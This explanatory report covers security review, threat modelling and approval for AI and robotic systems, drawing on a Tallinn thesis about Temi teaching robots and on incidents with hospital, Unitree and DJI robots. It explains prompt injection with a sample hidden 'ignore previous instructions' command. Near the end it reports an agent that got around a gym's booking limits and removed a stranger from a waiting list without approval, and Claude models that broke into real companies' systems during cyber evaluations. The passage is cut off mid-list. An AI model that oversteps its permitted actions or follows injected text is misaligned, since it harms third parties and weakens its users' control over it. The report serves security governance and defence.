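# Security governance for AI and robotic systems: required security review, threat modelling and defined responsibilities

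## What security review, threat modelling and approval mean

Security governance for AI and robotic systems is the set of roles, checks and decisions an organisation uses to determine whether such a system is secure enough to use, and to monitor it afterwards. Its main parts come from ordinary computer security. In a *security review*, people with security expertise who did not build the system examine its design, configuration and test results. *Threat modelling* means working out, from a description of the system, who could attack it, how, with what effect, and what to do about it. In *approval*, someone with authority over the organisation's risks decides whether the system may go into use.

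Reviewers check the system against the attacks listed in the threat model, and the approver uses their findings to decide whether to approve it. Each step can also happen without the others. For example, a team can list possible attacks without showing them to a reviewer, and a manager can approve a system that nobody has examined.

One example is an attendance application that a team at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia put on a Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen. A student presents a national ID card, and the robot compares the official photo with the student's face and records the student as present. In *Robot Assistants in Higher Education*, a master's thesis from the same university, Gafarli (2026) scored the system on a long list of security and ethical controls, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully implemented). The scores need some caution because Gafarli worked them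 out with the thesis supervisor, who had helped design and build the system, and because several rest on what the robot "likely" or "presumably" does.

### The four questions of threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners and academics, reduces threat modeling to four questions. Shostack (2024), one of the fifteen, explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* why the questions' wording matters.

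The team answers the question *What are we working on?* by drawing the system, often as a data flow diagram, which shows the parts and the data passing between them. For the attendance robot, the diagram would show the camera, the card reader on its USB hub, the application, the attendance database and the manufacturer's update service. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" covers the whole system, including parts the team finished long ago and can no longer easily change.

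*What can go wrong?* The plain wording is deliberate. Executives and engineers can both answer it, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a "threat". Gafarli raises one possibility for the robot: someone connects a laptop to its port and extracts data. (Checklists such as STRIDE, which sorts attacks into six kinds, make the search more systematic.)

Shostack lists four answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. The team could mitigate the risk by locking the port so that it takes only the card reader, or eliminate it by removing the card reader. It could accept the risk and leave the port open because staff always stand nearby, or transfer it through a contract that makes a supplier liable for the damage. Shostack treats the repair as separate from threat modelling, much as most people treat bug fixing as separate from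 testing.

The sources word the question *Did we do a good enough job?* slightly differently. Shostack's version ends in "a good job" and began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them and fixed them. The Manifesto's group changed it to "good enough" for organisations that are just starting. Shostack sees the appeal but thinks the change draws attention away from the longer term, since it is hard to say what "good enough" would be.

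The Manifesto also insists that everyone can and should do threat modelling, and warns against leaving it to a gifted "hero". Threat modelling differs from a security review mainly in who does it. The builders can and should model threats themselves because they know the system best, while a review needs people from outside the team. The *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly calls for assessors to be chosen for both technical expertise and independence.

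### Approval and residual risk

NIST's glossary entry *security authorization (to operate)* describes approval as a management decision in which a senior official authorises a system to operate and explicitly accepts the risk, based on an agreed set of protections. An approval therefore records that a particular person knew what could still go wrong and accepted that risk for the organisation, but it does not establish that the system is secure.

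*Residual risk* is the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place, according to NIST's entry for the term. Every system has some. If the Tallinn team locked the USB port, someone could still open the casing with a screwdriver, and an approver would have to decide whether that was tolerable in a classroom. If nobody made that decision, the organisation would carry the same risk without knowing it.

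### How they differ from penetration tests, ethics reviews and privacy assessments

A penetration test is only part of a security review, though people often confuse the two. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as trying to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary would use. Testers need something to attack, so the test tends to come late, whereas a team can model threats from a drawing. NCSC guidance quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares the test to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that internal processes work, and advises against relying on it as the main way of finding flaws. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* adds that teams that start from the architecture can concentrate on the systems that matter most, whereas a penetration test gives them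 "random" issues. A good review uses both methods, but the organisation still has to decide who accepts the remaining risk.

An ethics review is about whether a use is acceptable: whether people agreed to it, whether it treats them fairly and whether they can contest a decision. In a privacy assessment, reviewers trace personal data through the system to establish what is collected, why and how long it is kept. Both tend to assume that the system works as its designers intended, so a favourable privacy assessment can depend on a security question that the reviewers never considered. The attendance robot did well on privacy, with a 3 for opt-in consent and a 3 for keeping no face images, on the assumption that the software discards them after each check. But Gafarli gave it 0 for detecting changes to its own software. If an intruder had altered the face-matching module to keep the images,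 the robot would not have detected or reported the change.

### How AI systems and robots differ from ordinary software

AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, and most ordinary attacks work on them too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, therefore advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. A review still has to account for some risks that ordinary software, such as a payroll program, does not have.

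An AI system's behaviour comes from data. A programmer can read an ordinary program to see what it will do with a given input, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model picks its next word. Those rules came out of training, so an attacker who can corrupt the training data can corrupt them. The agencies are most concerned about AI agents, which can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. An agent may act differently on two identical prompts, may behave differently when it is being evaluated, and may show abilities that its designers did not foresee. The agencies conclude that the security risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for a reviewer than it would be for conventional software.

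Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares them with the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the exchange. The fix, standard by the 1980s, was to send the control signals on a separate channel. A language model has no separate channel and receives the developer's instructions and the document it has to read as one run of text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in the document, and the model may follow them. The NCSC's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

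SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop it completely with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. David C sees no equivalent defence for language models and thinks there may never be one, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no built-in way to tell which text is an instruction. Filters and training make a successful attack less likely, but the residual risk depends on what the model can access. The reviewer should imagine the attacker with direct access to every tool the model can use. David C suggests that if the organisation could not accept that, the task may not suit a language model.

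AI systems can also change after launch. Many organisations use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace it. Developers can usually list what a new version of ordinary software does differently, but this is much harder for a retrained model. The agencies recommend evaluating agents under changes in models, tools and access, and they give a hypothetical example of why a single check is not enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances and email and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. Even the simple attendance robot depends on outside parties. Its operating system receives updates from the manufacturer, and the robot stops responding when offline, so Gafarli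 infers that some functions run on remote systems.

Because robots move, tampering with their data can injure people, whereas the same kind of tampering in an office system would corrupt a record. *Impact of security on safety*, by Karachristou and Clark, analyses the threats to a welding cobot, a robot arm that shares its workspace with a human operator. In one of these threats, an attacker falsifies the robot's reported state, so that the operator loses control of it or gets hurt.

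### Safety and security

Safety usually means protection against accidents and malfunctions, while security means protection against people who mean harm. Some roboticists instead define safety as protecting the surroundings from the robot, and security as protecting the robot from its surroundings. *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) and *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) set out both versions and prefer the second. The first is more useful here because how to guard against a failure depends on its cause. According to *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), safety engineers commonly fix a range of uncertainties that the system must tolerate and design for the worst case within it. That works for worn brakes and power cuts, but an attacker will deliberately look for whatever lies outside the range, so the defender also has to study the attacker's aims, incentives and abilities.

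This is why a robot can pass a safety assessment and still be insecure. The assessors may confirm that the emergency stop button halts the arm but never ask who else can send the arm commands. According to *Robot hazards* (2018), most robots of the time lacked even simple authentication on the internal network linking sensors, motors and controller, so anyone who could physically reach that network might disrupt the robot completely. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) points out that safety functions can themselves become targets once they exist as software. Karachristou and Clark list two such attacks: suppressing an alarm, and remotely triggering the emergency stop to halt the work.

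The attendance robot fits the pattern. Gafarli gave it 3 on all four physical-safety controls, including an emergency stop and a rule that only authorised staff can move the robot. In the same assessment, Gafarli gave it 0 for securing login credentials and interfaces because the administrator accounts had no enforced password rules and no second login factor. The rule about who may move the robot can hardly be stronger than the accounts that enforce it, so the 3 for that rule seems too high.

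Safety standards have begun to include cybersecurity. ISO (2025), the international standards body, added cybersecurity requirements to the third edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, but only where they bear on robot safety. The requirements therefore seem not to cover an intruder who copies data from a robot without endangering anyone. The standard also applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not cover a robot in a lecture hall.

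### The people involved, and two ways of arranging the work

An *implementer* is the person or team that builds, configures or installs a system inside an organisation. The *provider* develops an AI system or robot and supplies it under its own name. The *integrator* combines it with other equipment, software and networks into a working installation. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The *system owner* is the named person within the deployer who is responsible for one system throughout its life. The *approving official* is the named person who can accept the residual risk and allow the system into use, or refuse. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative* uses the US government's term for this role, "authorizing official". One party can hold several of these roles. In Tallinn the robot's maker was a provider, while university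 staff wrote the application, fitted the card reader and ran the system in their own classrooms.

Organisations arrange security work among these people in two broad ways. In the first, security depends on the implementer's initiative. This seems to be common even where the stakes are high. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large Dutch organisations in critical sectors. They reported that employers seldom require threat modelling except for critical applications, and leave the follow-up to the development team. The attendance robot was built this way too. Gafarli found that technically skilled implementers carried the responsibility implicitly, and found no evidence of a formal security review, a threat model, defined security roles or an approval process. The robot still scored 3 for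 installing updates and for tracking software versions, which developers tend to do anyway, but it scored 0 for scanning for known vulnerabilities.

In the second arrangement, the institution makes security a condition of use. Gafarli's framework, for example, requires IT and cybersecurity staff to review every robot deployment, including how the robot joins the network, who can log in, and who will patch and audit it later. The implementers still do much of the work, but the system cannot be used until people outside the team have examined it and the approving official has agreed.

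## Why security is left to the people who build the system

Gafarli assessed three Temi teaching robots in Tallinn, including the attendance robot, and found no formal security review for any of them. The question-answering robot takes students' spoken questions in a computer networking lab, searches the course materials and passes what it finds to a language model. To have lab work checked, a student connects the marking robot to a router or switch with a USB adapter, and the robot compares the device's settings with a stored solution. If they match, it asks up to five oral questions, and the student must get three right.

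Gafarli's framework requires a review by IT and cybersecurity staff, and all three robots scored 1 for this requirement. On the thesis's scale of 0 to 3, a 1 means that someone handled the control informally or ad hoc, and a 2 means that they implemented it clearly but narrowly or inconsistently.

| Control | Attendance robot | Question-answering robot | Marking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students opt in to data collection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
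| A human supervisor for the robot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compulsory IT security involvement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University policies that cover robots | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots included in incident response | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Regular scans for known vulnerabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh login before sensitive operations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attendance robot received its score of 1 because its implementers had technical skills. The other two received theirs mainly because their software ran on university servers, which implies some contact with the IT department. IT staff were probably around in each case, but Gafarli found no sign that they had formally examined a design or that anyone had required them to. The university's ethics committee reviewed all three projects, so the university was able to put an outside check on a robot project.

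This is one master's thesis at one university, and the supervisor who helped with the scores had worked on all three robots. The 1s for the question-answering and marking robots are also partly based on a lack of records, so a review that nobody wrote down would have earned the same score. Still, the supervisor would probably have remembered a security review and had no obvious reason to hide one, so the finding that none took place seems fairly reliable.

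The policy scores are less reliable, and the attendance robot's 3 is probably wrong. Gafarli justified it by saying that the university had updated its acceptable-use and privacy policies to cover AI and classroom automation. But the other two robots, at the same university, scored 0 because there was no evidence of such updates. In the thesis's summary chapter, Gafarli finds no university-wide policy on robot assistants, and elsewhere in the attendance robot's own assessment, Gafarli writes that no document sets out acceptable use of robots.

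### Pilots that become routine

All three robots began as research pilots. Builders have good reasons to skip security work on a pilot, because it has few users and a short life, and the people who run it know each other. The attendance team accepted the risk of weakly protected administrator accounts because the pilot's exposure and scope were so limited, which may well have been the right decision for a pilot.

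A security decision can become inadequate if it stays the same as the system grows. The first attendance robot kept face data from volunteers. Its successor reads Estonia's national ID cards and sends results to a university database. Gafarli thinks the new version still cannot detect tampering with its software because the developers were concentrating on getting the ID cards to work.

The marking robot shows how a safeguard can depend on the conditions of the pilot. Users can change the stored solutions, the question bank or the pass thresholds without logging in again. Gafarli thinks this may be acceptable for a small, trusted team, and during the pilot the lecturer rechecked negative or doubtful results and kept the final say on grades. Those rechecks protect students from unfair failures, but if someone altered a stored solution so that bad work passed, the result would look like an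 ordinary pass and might never reach the lecturer. This matters much more once the marks are no longer provisional.

A pilot can become a service one semester at a time, with no obvious moment to ask for a security review. Purchases and products have such a moment, when the contract is signed or the product is launched. The evidence that pilots become services this way is thin, because it comes from three projects at one university and Gafarli describes the move to routine use partly as still to come.

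*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, all from organisations where AI was already part of core business processes. Thirteen described a rush to implement AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks, so the proportion is weak evidence about industry in general. The interviews do suggest that organisations well past the pilot stage also skip these steps.

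### Purchases that bypass IT

A security team can only examine systems it knows about. If a department buys a robot as teaching equipment, or subscribes to an AI tool as it would to a journal, the purchase may never pass through the office that keeps the list of computers and scans them for flaws.

Gafarli suspects that this happened with the attendance robot, and that nobody scanned it for vulnerabilities because it was not in the IT department's inventory. Gafarli adds that many robots and other connected devices are never included in an organisation's vulnerability management, but offers no figures. In the same assessment, Gafarli says that the IT department set up the robot's network profile, so somebody in IT apparently knew that it existed. Either one of these observations is wrong, or the network staff had registered the robot and the people who run the scans had not, which could easily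 happen in a large organisation. In that case, the IT department's knowledge of a system would be a poor guide to whether anyone has checked its security.

### Ethics and safety reviews mistaken for security reviews

Approval from an ethics committee can reasonably reassure a project leader that independent people have reviewed the project, but the committee will have considered questions other than security. Ethical scrutiny did change the attendance pilot in Tallinn. Many students were neutral or uneasy about the robot storing their biometric data, so the team switched to ID cards and stopped keeping face images. Nobody was in a similar position to complain about the administrator passwords, because students can see a camera pointed at them but not who has an account on the robot.

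In industrial robotics, security is more often confused with safety. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* states that people in robotics often mistake one for the other, and that both manufacturers and the standards of the time concentrated on safety. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) explains that older industrial robots had no connection to the outside world, so their makers had little reason to think about intruders, and making a robot reliable and safe was already hard enough. Safety rules became strict, but in 2021 they did not yet require any security measures. ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots has since closed part of that gap. Extensive safety documentation probably makes it harder to notice that nobody has asked about attackers.

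### Scarce expertise

Several studies since 2020 suggest that people who build machine learning systems have seldom learned how to attack them. Most of these studies are small, and the older ones predate the spread of chatbots and AI agents.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models from attack. Most of the organisations' machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). One would expect these organisations to do better than average, because 18 had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and none were start-ups.

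*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) covers the start-ups that Kumar and colleagues left out. It is based on interviews in which 15 practitioners at European start-ups were asked to draw their systems. Most of the practitioners did not understand enough to secure a system in production.

Many of the practitioners studied by Boenisch and colleagues (2021) cared about security in principle but did not know what they needed to defend against. The study takes its title from a remark, "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems". Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks on the researchers' list. The list included poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and evasion,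 in which an attacker crafts an input that the model will misjudge. Later papers give different sample sizes for the study. Kakkad and colleagues give 72 people, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83.

Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own survey of 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. They tested whether respondents' backgrounds were associated with concern about attacks on machine learning. The association was statistically significant for a background in security on both of their measures (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035), but not for a background in machine learning (0.056 and 0.101).

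This is weak evidence because 10 of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which leaves only two people for comparison. With so few, the gap between 0.035 and 0.056 means almost nothing. The result does agree with *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a questionnaire study which found that practitioners who reported more prior knowledge of such attacks also worried more about them.

If that pattern is real, it is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on implementers to ask for help. A team will request a security review only if it suspects that something could go wrong, and the teams that know least about attacks are the least likely to suspect it. Appel concludes from a literature review that the security of machine learning systems still depends largely on practitioners' awareness and education, which studies show are generally low. Even practitioners who know the risks struggle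 to evaluate their own systems. Other practitioners do not distinguish attacks on models from ordinary IT security, so they may expect too much of familiar protections such as firewalls.

Appel blames the low awareness partly on how little universities teach about machine learning security. Kakkad and colleagues asked 15 students at Carnegie Mellon, most of them specialising in information security, what they had learned from hacking competitions. Nine named attacks on websites and one named attacks on machine learning. Zhu and colleagues write that the training of roboticists hardly includes a security mindset.

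Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because some people who see the risk still do not act on it. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* includes a 2019 survey of people who use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework on which many robots run. Of the 52 respondents, 73% thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and the same share said their organisations were open to investing. Only 26% had invested, and 26% carried out security assessments or audits, while about half relied on firewalls and other defences around the robot. At an industrial ROS conference in 2020, 93% of 28 respondents thought that someone could hack their robot, but only 48% of 25 had taken any measures to protect it.

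People who volunteer for a security survey are probably more interested in security than their colleagues, so the true rates may be lower still. The source also has a stake in the findings. A forum post by the author announcing *Robot cybersecurity, a review* acknowledged support from Alias Robotics, a company that works on robot security, and the article recommends regular assessments by security experts. But many respondents knew there was a problem and had not acted on it, and this gap between belief and action is too large to be explained by who responded.

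### Many suppliers and no clear owner

One reason people don't act on security is that they believe it is someone else's job. The question-answering robot in Tallinn combines a robot and operating system from one company, an application by a university team, a language model from an outside provider, and servers and a network that the university runs. If an attacker got in, each party could blame another. All three robots scored 3 for human supervision, but the supervisors were the lecturers and researchers in the room. Their role was to watch for wrong answers and unfair marks, not to check for missing security updates.

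McCormack and colleagues heard about the same difficulty in companies. Ten of their 15 interviewees wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take their suppliers' compliance on blind faith. Some felt that even visiting the supplier's site would not be enough to confirm it. Some departments thought AI compliance was another department's job and regarded it as paperwork that kept them from their real work. Technical staff talked about vulnerabilities in the system, while staff in marketing or business development tended to assign responsibility to outside providers or the compliance team. The interviews were about trustworthy AI in general, including fairness and transparency as well as security, but there is no obvious reason why security would be an exception.

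This reliance on suppliers is hard to avoid. Of the 28 organisations that *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes, only two built their machine learning systems from scratch. Most worked from existing toolkits, and ten relied on ready-made services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Robotics experts tend to hold the suppliers responsible. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* reports a poll at the 2020 European Robotics Forum in which 43% said that the robot's vendor should be responsible for cyber incidents, 43% said the system integrator and 14% said the end user. The polling platform did not give the number of votes, but the percentages match a split of three, three and one among seven voters, so the poll may represent very few people.

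If it does reflect a common view, acting on that view is risky for users, who may wait a long time for the vendor to fix a problem. The article accuses several manufacturers of dismissing security problems or passing them on to their customers. For robots from ABB, a large manufacturer, it puts the average time to fix a publicly recorded vulnerability at more than four years, though ABB fixed some within 14 days.

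### What a review is worth, and to whom

It may be rational for an implementer to skip the review even if they understand the risk and know that nobody else will deal with it. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that much insecurity comes from misplaced incentives, because the people who could protect a system are often not the people who suffer when it fails.

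A small calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance of a serious security incident during the system's life if nobody reviews it, and *r* the fraction of that chance that a review would remove. Let *L* be the loss from an incident, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. On average, the review prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays the institution if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

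Now suppose that the implementer has to find the time and money for the review but would bear only a share *s* of the loss. The rest would fall on the institution, which would have to pay for the repairs, the lawyers and the apologies. For the implementer, the review pays only if

*s* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, *p* = 5%, *r* = 50%, *L* = 1,000,000, *c* = 10,000 and *s* = 10%. The review costs 10,000 and is worth 25,000 to the institution but only 2,500 to the implementer. The implementer should therefore want to avoid a review that the institution should want, even though both have the same facts and neither is being careless.

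With these numbers, the implementer would have to bear more than 40% of the loss for the review to be worthwhile to them. Few organisations would charge an employee 400,000 for a security incident, and few employees could pay it. It would be more practical for the institution to pay more than 7,500 of the review's 10,000 cost, so that the implementer would pay less than 2,500 and have reason to ask for one. Or the institution could take the decision away from the implementer by making review a condition of use.

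The same arithmetic gives a reason not to review every system to the same depth. At these values of *p* and *r*, a 10,000 review is worthwhile for the institution only if an incident would cost more than 400,000. An incident involving a classroom attendance robot seems unlikely to cost that much unless the robot opened a way into other university systems. Even with a million at stake, a review that removed less than 20% of the risk would not pay for itself. Nobody has a precise value for *r*, so an institution that requires reviews is partly relying on its reviewers to be good.

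Beliefs about *p* matter as much as incentives do. In the 2019 ROS survey, only 9% of respondents had witnessed a cyberattack on a robot, so the others could easily think attacks are rare. If an implementer puts the chance of an incident at 1% when it is really 5%, the review seems worth only 5,000, even to someone who would bear the whole loss. That person would need better training to be persuaded, and someone who bears only a tenth of the loss would need better incentives even after training.

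An institution can also be in the implementer's position, because when a system leaks students' data, part of the harm falls on the students. If *L* counts everyone's losses and the institution bears less than 40% of them, the review costs the institution more than it saves. Fines can raise the institution's share, but several people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues thought that companies often treat fines as an acceptable cost.

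The calculation leaves out implementers' professional pride and reputations, which will lead some to ask for a review that does them no financial good. It also leaves out some drawbacks of security that are hard to express in money. When Kakkad and colleagues asked their 12 professionals how security practices might affect a machine learning project, about two thirds expected the largest effect to be on the model's accuracy. A team whose success depends on accuracy would notice a drop immediately, but it would not see the incidents that security prevented. Appel likewise says defenders often have to trade security against accuracy, and cites other researchers' view that economics is the main driver of IT security.

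### How common review has become

Despite this, the share of organisations that say they have a process for assessing the security of their AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 survey, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Of all organisations in the 2026 survey, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% assess them once, and roughly a third still have no process.

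Some of this rise of 27 percentage points in a year is probably real. But the organisations were reporting on their own practices, and "assess" could mean that independent experts tested the tool or that someone read the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. A university like the one in Tallinn, with an ethics committee and helpful IT staff, might answer yes in good faith.

Respondents can also answer only for the tools they know about. If a department bought an AI service without telling anyone, a respondent could still say yes, so purchases that bypass IT push the figure up. The survey figures also do not show how often an assessment delayed or stopped a launch, or whether anyone fixed the problems it found. McCormack and colleagues' interviewees said that compliance checks mostly tested whether documents existed and much less whether they were any good, and that bonuses often depended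 on getting a certificate. Where that is true, an organisation can answer yes without having assessed its systems well.

Some of the increase between the years may also come from a change in who replied, unless the same organisations answered both times. The question covers only AI tools. For robots, the 26% in the 2019 ROS survey is much older, comes from 52 volunteers and concerns assessments and audits in general, so it cannot show whether robot users have made similar progress.

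## What has gone wrong in deployed systems

Six incidents between 2022 and 2026, three with robots and three with AI agents, are documented well enough to show what failed and who noticed. Much less is documented about the checks each system had passed beforehand, so the claim that a security review would have caught a flaw is usually an inference, stronger in some cases than in others. Flaws that reviewers catch before launch rarely make the news, so a list of incidents cannot show how often reviews succeed.

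### Hospital delivery robots

The Aethon TUG is a driverless cart that carries medicines and lab samples around hospitals, using lifts and opening doors. Staff log in through a web page to the central server that directs each hospital's fleet. Aethon says the robots work in more than 150 hospitals, 37 of them run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022).

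In late 2021, while working at a customer's hospital, Asher Brass, a researcher at the security company Cynerio, noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from the lifts and doors. The traffic led to the hospital robots' server, which showed hospital maps and pictures from the robots' cameras without requiring a login. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) traces the flaws to a basic design mistake. The security checks ran in the user's web browser, and the server accepted whatever the browser sent without checking it. According to *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an outsider could create administrator accounts or take control of the robots. CISA rated the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

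There is no sign that anyone used the flaws to attack a hospital. CISA knew of no public exploits, and the database entry for one of the flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2022-1066* (2022), still recorded no exploitation in April 2025. The customer's robots were not connected to the internet, but Cynerio found robots at several other hospitals that were, and could have controlled them from its laboratory.

Responsibility was divided between Aethon, which wrote the server software, and the hospitals, which ran the buildings and networks around it. Yet Aethon afterwards updated the software and also checked the firewalls at every site.

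A reviewer might have exposed the flaw by asking what the server checks when a request does not come from its own web page. Testers routinely try such requests, and Cynerio says the attack needed very little skill, so a review that included testing the server would very probably have found the problem. It is less certain that a hospital's review would have included such a test. Some of the more than 150 hospitals presumably asked Aethon about security before buying, yet the flaw remained. A questionnaire could not have exposed it unless Aethon already knew about it.

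### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree is a Chinese company whose robots are popular partly because they are affordable. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that its Go1 robot dog allowed remote access that the company had not disclosed. Anyone who found the web interface could, without logging in, see where the dogs were and watch live video from any online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

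That September the two researchers published a different flaw in two newer robot dogs and two humanoids. The robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth and use an encryption key to keep strangers out. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that every G1 humanoid has the same key, as do other Unitree models. Anyone with the key can take over any of these robots within Bluetooth range. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers say that an infected robot could then infect others nearby.

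IEEE Spectrum reports that Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, found Unitree robots sending data, possibly including sound and images, to servers in China without disclosure. The magazine reports no attack on a customer's robot, but the data transfers alone could harm an organisation with confidential premises.

Unitree was responsible for the keys, and it responded slowly. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In 2026, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed a flaw in how Unitree produces and unpacks its firmware. As of February 26, the flaw appeared to affect the company's whole current range.

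A reviewer at Unitree could have found the flaw just by asking whether each robot had its own key. It would have been much harder for a customer to discover. Nottinghamshire police in England, for example, had begun testing one of the affected robot dogs, and would have needed someone able to take its software apart to find the shared key. Makris said the force ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it.

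They could more easily have asked what researchers had found in Unitree's earlier products. From April 2025, a web search would have turned up the findings on the Go1. Those findings would have been a good reason to keep the dog on an isolated network with Bluetooth switched off, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends, though they would not have revealed the Bluetooth flaw. The force may have taken these precautions anyway.

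### A certified robot vacuum cleaner

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI ROMO robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). The login for his robot also gave him access to almost 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones (TechCentral.ie, 2026). DJI's servers apparently checked that he was a customer but not which robots were his.

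The known harm is that a stranger could see and hear into thousands of homes. The flaw was in DJI's servers, so owners could only protect themselves by unplugging the robot.

DJI responded that the ROMO had already received three security certifications, according to DroneDJ (2026). sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) lists the testing companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland among the certifiers. If the ROMO was certified before Azdoufal's discovery, as "already" suggests, it passed three outside assessments despite a serious flaw.

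One possible explanation is that the certificates applied to two models of the robot, while the flaw was in the servers behind them. Another is that DJI changed the servers after the tests. sUAS News argues more generally that a test shows only what the testers saw, under particular conditions and for a limited time, and that companies then present it as proof that a product is secure. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI promised to submit the ROMO and its app to independent security audits, as it had long done with its drones. This suggests that the three certificates had not involved such an audit.

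An office buying cleaning robots would have found three certificates reassuring. Its reviewer would have had to ask whether the certifiers tested the servers, and whether anyone had tried to reach one customer's robot from another customer's account. The provider can easily run that second test, which would almost certainly have exposed the flaw.

### An agent that booked a gym class

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his AI agent to book a gym class. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude model through OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents. It found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes weeks earlier than the system should have allowed, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cybersecurity organisation.

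Andrew then brought up a waiting list, and the agent removed another customer from it. According to AUSCERT, he asked whether the agent could improve his position, and the agent described the removal as testing its capabilities. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up. AUSCERT's version is considerably worse, because the agent acted on a question rather than a request. Either way, he had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it when he asked.

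The harm was small because only one person lost a place. According to Information Age, Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, so he presumably knew more about agents than most users do. But this was a personal assistant, and only Andrew was in a position to review it.

Two failures made the incident possible. The booking software did not check whether a customer had the right to cancel someone else's place, and its supplier could have found this with the same test that DJI needed. The agent could also take an irreversible action affecting a stranger without asking first. A reviewer could have found this by listing the agent's possible actions and asking which needed a person's approval. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended such approval, particularly where an agent deals with outside services or other users.

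That question might not have prevented the removal. A reviewer of a gym-booking assistant might have listed "book a class" and "cancel a class" and considered both harmless, because they would not have suspected that the software let customers cancel each other's bookings.

### Test environments connected to the internet

AI developers measure their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but the machines were online.

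Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. The harm was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
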